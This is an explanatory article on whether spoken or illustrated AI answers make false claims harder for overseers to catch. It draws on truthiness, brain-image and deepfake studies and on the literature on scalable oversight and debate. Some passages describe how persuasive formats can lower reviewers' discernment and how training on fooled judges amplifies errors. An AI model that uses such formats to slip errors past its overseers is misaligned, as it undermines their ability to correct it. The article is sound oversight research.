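# Do Audio and Images Make AI-Generated Claims Harder for People to Check?

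## What it means for a claim to be harder to check

Multimodal output is an AI system's answer or report that uses more than written text. It may be a spoken reply, a written reply with a photograph or chart, or an account of finished work with screenshots or a screen recording. The chatbots of the early 2020s answered mostly in text. By the autumn of 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT could mix text, visuals and interactive elements in one answer and choose the format itself. It could also hold spoken conversations, and it offered agents, which are programs that keep working towards a goal between conversations and return the results for the user to review.

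Some AI-generated claims are false, and a person often has to notice the errors. The question is whether people catch fewer errors in multimodal output than they would in plain text.

Suppose a cook asks an assistant whether dried red kidney beans can go straight into a slow cooker on low, and the assistant says they can. This is wrong because raw kidney beans contain a toxin that boiling destroys but a slow cooker on low can leave largely intact. The cook might read the answer as text, hear it in a pleasant voice while chopping onions, or see it above a photograph of chilli. The claim is the same in each case, and no version gives any evidence for it. If cooks who read the text alone reject the claim more often than cooks who hear it or see it with the photograph, the form of the answer has made the error harder to catch.

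### Overseers and scalable oversight

Unlike the cook, who decides for one kitchen, an overseer decides more generally whether an AI output stands, goes back for correction, or becomes training material. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into monitoring a system and intervening when something looks wrong, and spreads it over several people. An operator may watch single outputs while a specialist reviews borderline cases and developers follow the system's behaviour over time. One example is a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. Its output is multimodal, with suspect regions highlighted on the scan and a probability given. A radiologist reviews what the tool flags, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. The highlighting is useful here because it shows the radiologist where to look.

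According to the same account, whether an overseer catches an error depends on how detectable the error is, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work. A voice or a picture could change how detectable an error is without changing how much the overseer knows.

Checking a claim gets harder when the system knows more than the person does. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used "scalable supervision" for the difficulty of training a system towards a goal that takes too many resources to evaluate often. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers also use the term for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems accurately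 on tasks they could not judge well unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, want such methods because human feedback, if developers go on using it to align their models, has to stay accurate even as the models pass expert level. These methods are still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using them in production, so people's ordinary judgment still matters a good deal.

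### Three things that "trust" runs together

When somebody reports that people "trust" spoken or illustrated answers more, the word can cover three different measurements.

Three measures help show how hard a claim is to check. The acceptance rate is the share of claims a person takes to be true, counted separately for true and false claims. Discernment is how well the person tells true claims from false ones, regardless of how readily they believe claims in general. Verification effort is what the person does to check a claim, such as rereading, opening a source or running a test.

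Acceptance rate, effort and discernment can easily vary separately. A person who believes everything has a high acceptance rate and a person who believes nothing has a low one, but neither has any discernment. Effort doesn't guarantee discernment either. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online. They became more confident in the system's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Anyone who measured only how much they searched would have judged this to be good oversight.

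Psychologists separate discernment from readiness to believe using signal detection theory, which they borrowed from the study of faint sounds. In a hearing experiment, a listener has to say whether a tone was present. Each trial produces some impression of loudness, and the listener says "yes" when it passes a cut-off. For claims, the impression is something like plausibility. True claims feel more plausible on average than false ones, but the two distributions overlap, so some false claims feel more plausible than some true ones. Discernment is how far apart the two distributions are. Response bias, a person's general readiness to say "true", depends on where the cut-off is.

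The formulas need only the two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(true claims accepted) − z(false claims accepted)

c = −½ [z(true claims accepted) + z(false claims accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the curve's area to its left. The point is measured from the middle of the curve in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, so 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 40% gives −0.25. The conversion stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so the step from 97% to 99% is about nine times as long as the step from 50% to 52%.

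A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell true from false, and higher values mean better discernment. A c of zero means the person favours neither answer, and a negative c means they lean towards answering "true". Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) used these formulas in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* to analyse how people judged true and false headlines about COVID-19. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied the same theory in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* to people who oversee AI systems and must spot inaccurate or unfair outputs.

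### A thousand claims

Suppose a reader judges 1,000 claims from an AI system, 100 of which are false. (The numbers are invented.) When the claims appear as plain text, the reader accepts 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. When pictures appear beside the claims, the reader accepts more of the false ones. This could happen in two different ways.

| | True claims accepted, of 900 | False claims accepted, of 100 | d′ | c | Correct verdicts, of 1,000 |
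|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 720 (80%) | 40 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 780 |
| Pictures, looser standard | 783 (87%) | 52 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 831 |
| Pictures, poorer discernment | 720 (80%) | 55 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 765 |

A reader with a looser standard can tell true from false as well as before but is more willing to say "true". Twelve more errors get through, but the reader also accepts 63 true claims that they used to reject, so the number of correct verdicts rises. A study that reported only the percentage of correct answers would record an improvement. Whether it is one depends on how much harm an accepted error could do. It probably is for pub-quiz answers, but not for claims about kidney beans.

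A reader whose discernment worsens accepts the same number of true claims as before but 15 more false ones, because the false claims now seem more like the true ones.

The two problems need different remedies. A reader with a looser standard needs to tighten it, and a warning or a penalty for passing errors might be enough to bring the number of errors passed back to 40, though the reader would no longer accept those 63 true claims. The same warning can also bring the number down to 40 for the reader with poorer discernment, but only if acceptance of true claims falls to about 68%. That reader would wrongly reject some 290 true claims, compared with 180 for the reader of plain text. Restoring the original performance requires better information, such as a source to compare, or removing whatever made true and false claims harder to tell apart.

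Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the same warning about factories. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their response bias changes. The remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to see the faults. Similarly, instructions about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they can tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

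In the table, c moves from −0.3 to −0.5 under poorer discernment, although the reader accepts just as many true claims as before. This happens because c measures how far the cut-off is from the midpoint between the two spreads, and that midpoint shifts when false claims start to feel more plausible. Looking at both acceptance rates alongside c is therefore safer. d′ measures discernment alone only if both spreads are bell-shaped and equally wide. Plain true-or-false answers cannot confirm this, and testing the widths takes graded ratings. A small difference in d′ between groups with very different acceptance rates may therefore not reflect a real difference in discernment.

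### What the picture or the voice is doing

Added media play three roles, and the right response differs between them.

An illustrative image, such as the photograph of the chilli, is related to a claim but gives no evidence for or against it. A careful reader would judge the claim about beans the same way without the photograph, so any change in acceptance caused by the photograph is a mistake in reasoning, even if it leads the reader to accept a true claim.

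Now suppose the assistant adds a chart showing the temperature inside the pot reaching boiling point within an hour. The chart is an evidential image, meaning a picture, chart, screenshot or video that someone offers as proof. If it is sound, a careful reader should believe the claim more, so an experiment that finds higher acceptance doesn't by itself show that readers are making a mistake. The experiment also needs to test whether readers can tell a sound chart from a fabricated or irrelevant one.

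Speech replaces the written text of a claim, whereas a picture accompanies it. Changing text to speech doesn't change the evidence for the claim, so a recording and a transcript of the same sentence deserve the same verdict.

Whether a file is evidence depends on the claim. The chilli photograph is no evidence that the beans are safe, but it would be some evidence that a person once made chilli.

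The image may also be genuine. An image's authenticity doesn't determine whether the claim beside it is true, yet much public worry about AI-made pictures concerns only authenticity. A generated diagram can accompany a true claim, for example. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) included the opposite case in an experiment with 802 participants in Austria. One version of a social media post used an unaltered video of the politician Ursula von der Leyen as evidence for a misleading caption. The paper also distinguishes finding a video credible from believing what it conveys, since a viewer may doubt a clip and still come to believe its message. People's ability to spot fakes is therefore a poor guide to whether they would notice the error about the beans. Software that detects generated images wouldn't catch that error either, because it would correctly classify the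 chilli picture as genuine.

### Quick judgment, careful judgment and the realism heuristic

A photograph that proves nothing can still influence people, and the usual explanation is that people process messages in two ways. They may process a message carefully, examining the content and weighing the reasons, or quickly, relying on a heuristic, which is a rule of thumb already in memory. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, gives the example of a long message, whose length alone can suggest that the argument is strong before anyone has read it.

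The name of Sundar's MAIN model stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, four features of digital media. Modality is the form in which information arrives: text, speech, still image, chart or video. In Sundar's account, a feature supplies a cue that triggers a heuristic, which people then use to judge quality and credibility. For sound and pictures, the main candidate is the realism heuristic, the rule that what looks or sounds like the real world is more likely to be true. The old belief that pictures cannot lie rests on this rule. Text has to be put into words by a writer and decoded by a reader, which leaves room for noise and deception, whereas sound and moving pictures resemble life and need little decoding.

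The same chapter also lists rules of thumb that could make added media less convincing. A flashy presentation can seem to lack substance, which Sundar calls the bells-and-whistles heuristic, and too much happening at once can distract people and put them off. Several studies of news and educational material had also found that college-age participants rated text, or text with pictures, more favourably than audio or video. Sundar guessed that people gave a text page some of the respect they gave newspapers. The model therefore predicts only that added media can raise belief if people take them as a sign of realism and not gimmickry, and studies have to test which of the two people see.

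Quick judgments are right most of the time, and a heuristic may guide careful thought as well as replace it. Puebla and colleagues tried to force quick judgment by having 634 participants hold a five-digit number in mind while they judged each headline. As expected, participants remembered the numbers less well and answered more slowly, but they did not accept more false headlines. Showing that a voice or picture takes up attention therefore does not show that it makes people accept more false claims.

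### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about multimodal output runs as follows.

1. Added media make people readier to accept a claim.
2. The gain extends to false claims, so more errors pass.
3. People check less when the media are present.
4. All this also holds for overseers, who may be expert, paid and forewarned.
5. Overseers' judgments decide what models learn and what agents may do.

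If the premises hold, overseers will miss more errors from a system that speaks and draws than from one that only writes, and some of those errors will end up in later models or in actions that somebody approved. The argument depends on the claim about false statements, but not on the claim that people check less, because people can miss errors even when they check just as hard. If the claim about overseers is false, there would still be a problem for cooks and the public, but not much of one for AI oversight.

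People's readiness to accept a claim is the easiest part to test. Researchers can present the same claims with or without a picture, or in writing or speech, and randomly assign which version each person gets. The wording has to stay the same, otherwise it may explain any difference in acceptance. Such an experiment can show that the format affects acceptance without showing why. The cause might be the realism heuristic, or it might be processing fluency, the felt ease of taking something in, which people can mistake for a sign of truth.

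To show that audio or images cause more errors to pass, an experiment has to include both true and false claims and measure how often people accept each. Many studies of misinformation show people only falsehoods. Those studies can reveal that people accepted more falsehoods, but without the acceptance rate for true claims, researchers can't calculate d′ or c to tell whether people's discernment (d′) or their standard for accepting claims (c) changed. When images are presented as evidence, some of them must really support their claims, or else the best policy would be to ignore every image.

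Evidence about checking has to come from what people do, such as which sources they open, whether they replay a clip, and whether they run the code. Time spent is a poor substitute, because a recording takes just as long to play when nobody is thinking about it. The GPT-4 experiment suggests that how checking affects people's verdicts also matters.

Testing the claim about overseers requires participants who resemble them. Results from website volunteers who judge trivia for small payments are weak evidence of how a radiologist, or a programmer reviewing an agent's work, would behave. Those professionals know the subject, may lose something by being wrong, and have usually heard that the system makes mistakes. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust AI outputs too much,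 and override the outputs when necessary. An informative experiment would recruit professionals like these, warn them to expect errors, and vary only the form of the output. Expertise might protect them, but experts may also have learned, with good reason, to rely on images in their field, which could make them more vulnerable when an image misleads.

The last premise is more about how institutions use human judgments than about how people think. Evidence for it would be records of how companies use human ratings in training and which actions an agent needs a person's approval to take. A misled overseer does less damage if automatic tests catch the same errors, but the damage can grow when human verdicts are the training signal. According to Kenton and colleagues, if a judge is as easily convinced when a model argues for a wrong answer as when it argues for a right one, training the model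 on the judge's verdicts risks amplifying the judge's mistakes.

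## Pictures that illustrate a claim without supporting it

The photograph of chilli above the claim about kidney beans shows what the claim is about but gives no reason to believe it. Psychologists have studied pictures like this by showing people short statements, some with a photograph and some without, and asking whether each one is true. People answer "true" slightly more often when there is a photograph. Researchers call this the truthiness effect, after the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut rather than from books. These studies are the most direct evidence on whether adding media makes people more likely to accept a claim, including a false one.

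### Celebrities, dead or alive

*Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2012) began with a quiz about famous people. "Nonprobative" means offering no proof either way. Ninety-two psychology students in New Zealand saw 80 names one at a time, half of them moderately well known and half obscure. Some students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" for every name, and the others judged "This famous person is dead". The researchers asked them to answer within three seconds. Half of the names came with a photograph of the person at work, such as the politician John Key at a podium with microphones and a flag.

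The same photographs made students more likely to agree with whichever claim they saw, that a person was alive or that the person was dead. A photograph of somebody giving a speech shows that the person was alive once, and a student might take it as a faint sign that they still are. If that explained the effect, the photographs should have made "dead" less believable.

The result replicated with 48 Canadian students and new names. In both experiments, the photographs had a clear effect on obscure names but not on better-known ones, although the difference between the two kinds of name was statistically reliable only in the Canadian data.

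The researchers also tested whether the effect arises because people trust photographs, as the realism heuristic would suggest. They gave another 54 students a list of mostly obscure names. Some of these students saw photographs with half of the names, and the others saw written descriptions of the same photographs. Key's would have read "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". The descriptions raised agreement about as much as the pictures did. An experiment this small could have missed a moderate difference between the two, but it suggests that the effect doesn't depend on anything special about photographs. This complicates the comparison between multimodal output and plain text, because an assistant that adds irrelevant detail to a written answer might gain the same extra belief without showing a picture.

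In the last experiment, 70 students judged whether trivia claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches" were true. Half the time, the claim appeared with a photograph of its subject, in this case macadamia nuts. Photographs again raised agreement, most clearly for difficult claims, which people get right only 40% to 60% of the time. These students already leaned towards "true" without photographs, and photographs increased that tendency, so the photographs were not merely correcting excessive doubt.

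In the 2012 paper, the effect is a shift in c, which measures response bias. In later experiments, mostly the same team found no consistent change in d′, which measures discernment. So, like the looser standard in the example of the thousand claims, the photographs led readers to accept more true claims as well as more false ones.

A "looser standard" is only one possible explanation for the value of c, which would be the same whether a photograph made people less demanding or made every illustrated claim feel slightly more plausible. If claims feel more plausible, telling readers to be stricter in general is a poor remedy, because they would also reject more of the true claims that came without a picture. They would need to be stricter about the illustrated claims alone.

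### Why a picture might feel like a reason

The leading explanation is processing fluency. A reader who is unsure about the claim "The liquid metal inside a thermometer is magnesium" (it is mercury) searches memory for anything related, perhaps other liquid metals or a school chemistry lesson, and tends to look for reasons the claim could be true. A photograph of a thermometer makes that search easier by bringing the glass tube and silvery liquid to mind, but it doesn't help the reader decide between magnesium and mercury. The reader notices that the thinking went smoothly, but not that the photograph was the cause. Because familiar, true things usually do come to mind easily, the reader takes the ease as a sign of truth.

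The same answer has other possible explanations. The reader may search the picture for support. One pilot participant, thinking aloud in a later study, accepted the claim about macadamia nuts because they "kind of look like peaches". Or the reader may assume that whoever added the picture meant it as evidence, because people normally expect others to tell them only what is relevant. Psychologists call this the illusion-of-evidence account. It would matter for AI systems, since a user could reasonably wonder why an assistant would include a picture that had no bearing on the answer.

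For a simple claim about thermometers, fluency and the illusion of evidence lead to the same prediction. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, distinguished between the two explanations by using comparisons, such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than roses" three months from now. People judge a comparison by thinking first about its subject (shrimp) and then checking it against the referent (roses). A photograph of shrimp should therefore make this thinking easier, while a photograph of roses should make it harder. If people treated any relevant picture as evidence, both photographs should increase belief.

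In two experiments, with 603 and 597 online workers, each person judged twelve such claims. Some people compared goods that are easy to picture, like shrimp and roses, while others compared obscure ones, like betel and leghorn. The table gives the share of "true" answers.

| | Photo of the subject | No photo | Photo of the referent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, obscure goods | 61.5% | 52.6% | 49.7% |
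| Experiment 1, familiar goods | 54.0% | 53.6% | 45.8% |
| Experiment 2, obscure goods | 58.0% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Experiment 2, familiar goods | 53.8% | 52.3% | 47.0% |

Photographs of the subject raised belief when the goods were obscure, while photographs of the referent lowered it when the goods were familiar. Researchers call this second effect falsiness. Both patterns fit the fluency account. A picture of betel helps someone who doesn't know what betel looks like, but anyone can imagine shrimp without a picture. A picture of roses makes it harder to think about shrimp, which is otherwise easy. It interferes less with thinking about betel, which is already harder.

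Another possible explanation is that a photograph makes whatever it shows seem important, and so more likely to have gone up in price. That would explain why the two kinds of photograph had opposite effects, but Zhang and colleagues reply that it would not explain why familiarity mattered. The table supports them. If pictures made goods seem important, especially goods that people barely knew, a photograph of an obscure referent should have lowered belief the most, but it had little or no effect.

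The evidence for fluency is still indirect, because ease was inferred from the design of the experiments rather than measured. The claims were also about future prices, which participants could not know, and participants were told to go by intuition. This setting is useful for finding the cause of a bias, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often the bias misleads someone trying to check an answer.

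### Illustrating every answer or only some

All of the experiments so far used a within-person design, in which each person saw some claims with a photograph and some without. In a between-person design, one group sees only illustrated claims and another sees only plain ones. The choice of design changes the result here.

*Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) reports eight experiments on trivia claims. In each of the first three, about 200 online workers saw a mixture of claims with a related photograph, an unrelated photograph or none. Related photographs shifted c, a measure of response bias, by 0.16 towards "true", enough to raise a person's rate of "true" answers from 50% to roughly 56%. A fourth experiment used only false claims and asked 65 British students to rate each from 1 to 9. The average was 5.25 with a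 related photograph and 5.06 with none, so the effect extended to false claims.

Two further experiments also mixed claims with and without pictures, but each person saw only related photographs or only unrelated ones. Related photographs again raised belief, by 0.17, while unrelated ones, such as a lizard beside the claim about thermometers, lowered it by 0.10.

In the final two experiments, no one saw a mixture of claims with and without photographs. Each experiment divided 301 people into three groups, which saw related photographs with every claim, unrelated photographs with every claim, or no photographs. The truthiness effect disappeared, with a pooled estimate for related photographs of −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.07).

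The fluency account can explain this, because people notice when thinking is easier than they expected. When only some claims have pictures, those claims feel easier than the plain ones have led people to expect. When every claim has a picture, none feels unusually easy. The researchers also suggest a simpler explanation, that a picture stands out as a clue only when some claims have one and others don't. They doubt that people in the all-picture groups simply ignored the photographs. In another between-person experiment by the team, people took slightly longer over illustrated claims throughout, with no sign that they were learning to skip the pictures.

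King-Nyberg (2025) objects in *The Photo-Truthiness Effect* that these between-person tests, with only about 100 people per group, may have lacked the power to detect a small effect. People differ so much in how readily they say "true" that such a test needs many more people to detect one. But the within-person experiments that used the same claims gave a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.25, which doesn't overlap with the between-person interval, so an effect of the usual size is unlikely in the all-picture groups. An effect of up to about 0.07, less than half the usual size, remains quite possible.

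If these results carry over to AI assistants, putting a picture beside every answer should do little to change what users believe. If an assistant illustrates only some answers, users should be more likely to believe those. An assistant that chooses the format of each answer itself, as ChatGPT could by late 2026, is likely to illustrate only some.

The effect of pictures on discernment depends on which claims get them. The experiments gave photographs to true and false claims equally often, but an assistant won't necessarily do the same. The reader in the earlier example accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. A shift of 0.16 on every claim would raise those figures to about 84% and 46% and leave d′ at 1.1. If only the false claims had pictures, the reader would accept 80% and 46%, and d′ would fall to 0.9. So a bias that leaves discernment unchanged in a balanced experiment can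 reduce it when false claims are more likely to have pictures. Conversely, an assistant that illustrated only claims it had good grounds for would slightly improve its readers' discernment.

The reassuring conclusion about an assistant that illustrates everything is less certain. Its users also read emails, search results and perhaps answers from a chatbot that uses fewer pictures, and any of these could set their expectations. The experiments lasted minutes and used only trivia, so they cannot show whether people compare an answer with the rest of one conversation or with everything they have read that day. They also didn't use AI-generated pictures or chatbot answers. A chatbot usually gives some reasons for its claim, and the reader has usually asked the question and wants to know the answer.

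### The case of the brain images

Research on longer texts that contain arguments has a cautionary history. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, reported that pictures of the brain made scientific writing more convincing. In their first experiment, as described in Lumen Learning's teaching text *The Replication Crisis*, 156 students each read three articles, one with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. The students rated the scientific reasoning more highly when there was a brain image, but not when there was a bar graph. In another experiment, each person read a single news article about using brain scans to detect lies. Readers who saw a brain image beside it agreed more with the conclusion, by 0.26 points on a four-point scale.

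Other scholars took up the finding eagerly, and some worried about misleading brain scans in court. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on the finding but had trouble reproducing the basic effect. They then ran ten experiments with the same lie-detection article and 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original ones, the brain image raised ratings by 0.07 points (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), or about 2% of the length of the scale.

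Two members of this team, Newman and Garry, had also worked on the original truthiness experiments, so the researchers had to explain why the trivia photographs worked and the brain image didn't. They suggested that most people know too little about the frontal lobes for a scan to bring anything to mind, while a photograph of a bowl of macadamia nuts is easy to connect with other knowledge. The design may matter too, because each person read only one article, with or without the image, and the trivia photographs also failed in that arrangement. Michael and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in which every student read three articles, so a brain image might still help an article when the same reader sees others without one.

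Neuroscience in words had more effect than the images. The team also repeated an experiment in which people rated bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without irrelevant neuroscience in the text. Across the original study and five repetitions, people found the explanations 0.40 points more satisfying on a seven-point scale when the neuroscience was included. Hook, who ran separate experiments on brain images with Farah, similarly told Munoz of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that neuroscience may be especially persuasive, but not necessarily because of the images.

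A long chatbot answer with a technical diagram is more like the lie-detection article than like a line of trivia. That is mildly reassuring about the diagram, at least when it is only decoration, but an overseer who worried only about pictures might overlook the prose, which is the more persuasive part of the answer.

### A small effect that varies from claim to claim

King-Nyberg's master's thesis is the most detailed recent study of the truthiness effect. It reports six preregistered experiments, whose plans were filed publicly beforehand, making it harder to present only the analyses that worked. According to the thesis's review, earlier studies typically found an effect near d = 0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The true effect may be smaller, since studies that find nothing are less likely to be published in a journal.

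The experiments tested whether photographs have a larger effect when people can't see them while judging a claim. People who can see a photograph may suspect its influence and allow for it. One group judged claims with the photographs on screen, as usual. Another group first saw the claims, half of them with photographs, then spent several minutes on something else, and finally judged the claims without any pictures. The delay made little difference to the size of the effect. In pooled data from 1,454 people, a photograph raised "true" answers from 54% to 58% under the usual procedure, and from 75% to 80% under the delayed one.

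People in the delayed group had already come across each claim once, and King-Nyberg attributes the rise from 54% to 75% to that repetition, a well-known cause of belief. The rise was unrelated to pictures and about five times as large as the effect of a photograph.

A gain of four points would lead the reader of a thousand claims to accept about four more of the 100 false claims and 36 more of the 900 true ones. This estimate may be slightly too high, because the pooled data leave out the fifth experiment, in which photographs had no detectable effect under either procedure. The delayed group in that experiment had seen the photographs without the claims, and the thesis treats that as a different test. But the other group followed the usual procedure and still showed only d = 0.11. King-Nyberg attributes this to chance, which is plausible because, with 138 people in that group, the experiment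 had less than a 70% probability of detecting an effect of the expected size.

The effect also varied widely between claims. Photographs raised belief in most of the 56 claims, but under the usual procedure they lowered it in 12. Several of the strongest reversals recurred across experiments, so they were probably not all due to chance. Photographs made people less likely to believe the false claim that a sea urchin's mouth is on its top (it is underneath). Under the usual procedure, they also made people less likely to believe the true claim that Alberto Fujimori was president of Peru.

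King-Nyberg suspects that people took some of these photographs as evidence against the claim. Someone who looks at a photograph of a sea urchin and sees no mouth on top has a reason to doubt the claim, even though the researchers chose the picture because it seemed to prove nothing. If so, a picture meant only to illustrate a claim can also serve as evidence about it, and an AI company could not be sure that a picture was harmless just because its designers saw no evidence in it.

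It would also be hard to predict which claims a picture will make more believable. Some claims were consistently more believable than others across experiments, with an agreement score of 0.82 out of 1. The boost from a photograph was much less consistent, at 0.28, and had no obvious connection with whether the claim was true. Part of that inconsistency is noise, since most of the boosts were small.

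Photographs mattered more in quick judgments. For answers given after two seconds, the thesis estimates that people said "true" 73% of the time with a photograph and 67% without. At five seconds the figures were 63% and 59%, and at ten seconds they were 56% and 54%. These estimates don't show that overseers should slow down, because nobody assigned people to answer quickly or slowly. Those who took ten seconds may have been more doubtful to begin with, or stuck on a harder claim. Looking at a photograph also takes time, which makes response times harder to compare. When King-Nyberg compared whole claims instead of single answers, response times did not predict which claims gained most from a photograph. An experiment that made some people wait before answering would be a better test of whether slowing down reduces the effect of photographs.

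### After two days, and when people know the subject

The effect can persist after the picture is gone. In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time*, Fenn, Newman and colleagues (2013) asked people to judge trivia claims, half of them shown with photographs. For example, the claim that the Mona Lisa has no eyebrows appeared with a photograph of somebody looking at the painting from a distance. The same people judged the same claims again 48 hours later, without photographs. They were still more likely to judge a claim true if it had first appeared with a picture, and the effect was about as large as before.

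Some of this may be consistency, since a person who remembers answering "true" on Monday has a reason to give the same answer on Wednesday. King-Nyberg's delayed procedure avoids that problem because people had not judged whether the claims were true when they saw the photographs. The photographs still affected their later answers, though after minutes rather than days. The two results suggest that removing a picture before asking for a verdict offers little protection, and that a decorative picture in a report could still affect what a reviewer believes when the subject comes up again later in the week.

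Knowledge of the subject offers better protection. The celebrity photographs had no clear effect on claims about the better-known names, and pictures of shrimp had no effect on claims about shrimp. King-Nyberg also describes work by Abed, Fenn and Pezdek (2017), who paired photographs with descriptions of people's personalities. The photographs influenced judgments about little-known people more than judgments about close friends or oneself, for which people had plenty of other information.

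A radiologist reading about scans, or a programmer reading about a familiar program, should therefore be harder to sway with a decorative picture than a student guessing at trivia. But people need scalable oversight for tasks they cannot judge well unaided. An overseer at the limit of their knowledge is in much the same position as the student looking at an obscure name, though the overseer will usually have more than three seconds.

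## Photographs, charts and video offered as evidence

Suppose the assistant that recommended the slow cooker adds a video of a cook putting dried kidney beans in the pot, setting it to low and eating the chilli that evening. If the footage is genuine, it is good evidence that the cook ate these beans, but poor evidence that the method is safe, because the clip ends before anyone could have fallen ill and the next batch of beans might contain more of the toxin.

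Recordings can support claims that a particular event happened, but they seldom support general claims, such as what is safe to eat or what a government should do. A viewer who draws a general conclusion from a clip can go wrong in several ways. The clip may be fake, or it may be genuine but show something other than what the caption describes. Even if the caption is accurate, the conclusion may not follow.

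Good evidence should change minds. If people believe a claim more when it comes with a video, that is a problem only if video increases belief in false claims as much as in true ones, or if believing that the event in the video happened leads people to accept a general claim that the video doesn't support.

### Believing that it happened and agreeing with the message

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) measured whether people believed an event had happened separately from whether they agreed with the message. Their first experiment tested 48 professionally made political advertisements on 4,266 Americans, and their second tested 24 widely watched YouTube clips about COVID-19 on 3,343 Americans. Each person was assigned three or four messages. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned the person to watch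 the clip, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or get no new information. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, they asked whether Sanders had actually said that public colleges should be free, and whether the person agreed that they should be.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
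|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video against transcript | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.30) | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) |
| Agreement with the message, video against transcript | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16) |
| Agreement with the message, transcript against nothing | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.11) | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) |

A typical viewer was about as sure that the event had happened as a transcript reader at the 60th percentile. On agreement with the message, the typical viewer matched a transcript reader at only the 53rd or 54th percentile. The pattern held for people of different ages, parties and levels of digital literacy. It also held across the 72 messages: the largest effect on agreement was smaller than the smallest effect on belief in the event. (The statistical model pulls the estimates for single messages towards the average, so they look more alike than they really are.)

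The viewers were right to be more confident that the events had happened. Anyone could invent a transcript, but making a convincing fake video of a senator took some skill in 2021. All the clips were also unmanipulated, so the viewers' extra belief was in real events. The experiments therefore confirm that video makes people more willing to believe that an event took place, but they cannot show how video affects belief in events that never happened.

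The small effect on agreement is only partly reassuring. Many of these people had probably held views on college fees or the minimum wage for years, while someone who asks an assistant about beans may have no view and could be easier to persuade. The surveys also made people pay attention to whatever they were given. Wittenberg and colleagues note that video may have more influence on social media, where people choose what to look at and might stop for a clip but scroll past a paragraph.

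### False stories with and without video

Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false stories about the disappearance of flight MH370 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The stories were presented as text, with AI-generated images, or with real video taken out of context. Participants found all three versions equally credible for MH370, but for Ukraine they found the version with video more credible than the other two.

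The researchers conclude that the effect of visual disinformation depends on context, and that misplaced video works best as false evidence on polarising issues. That may be right, but two topics are too few to show that polarisation is the reason. Another possible reason is that the war has produced a great deal of footage, so readers expect a story about it to come with a clip, while they don't expect footage of an airliner that vanished.

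Earlier comparisons also reached different results. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. In one, people found three false news stories more credible as video than as text or audio. The other used six deepfakes (recordings altered with AI to make someone appear to say or do something they did not) and nine real videos, and found no difference between the formats in how well people told true from false. Groh and colleagues suspect that the results conflict partly because each experiment used so few clips. That seems likely, since a single badly made or unusually plausible clip can decide the result of a three-clip experiment.

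People may also absorb the message of a clip they distrust. Weikmann and colleagues tested posts about Ursula von der Leyen in Austria in the spring of 2023, asking people how credible the posts were and what they believed after seeing them. One group saw a genuine interview clip about Christian values with an accurate caption. The other three groups saw a caption claiming that von der Leyen welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One of these groups saw it with the same genuine clip, another with a "cheapfake" into which the researchers had cut audio from other interviews, and the third with a deepfake that used a voice imitator and altered lip movements.

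On a seven-point scale, viewers rated the cheapfake half a point less credible than the accurate post, and the deepfake about a full point less. Yet both fakes left people more inclined to think that von der Leyen wanted to give preference to Christian refugees. The average belief rating was 3.47 after the accurate post, 4.25 after the cheapfake and 4.01 after the deepfake. The genuine clip with the false caption scored 3.87, which did not differ reliably from any of the others. Differences in credibility did not explain the differences in belief. The researchers suggest that people remembered seeing and hearing von der Leyen say the words, and that this outweighed their doubts, but they could not test this.

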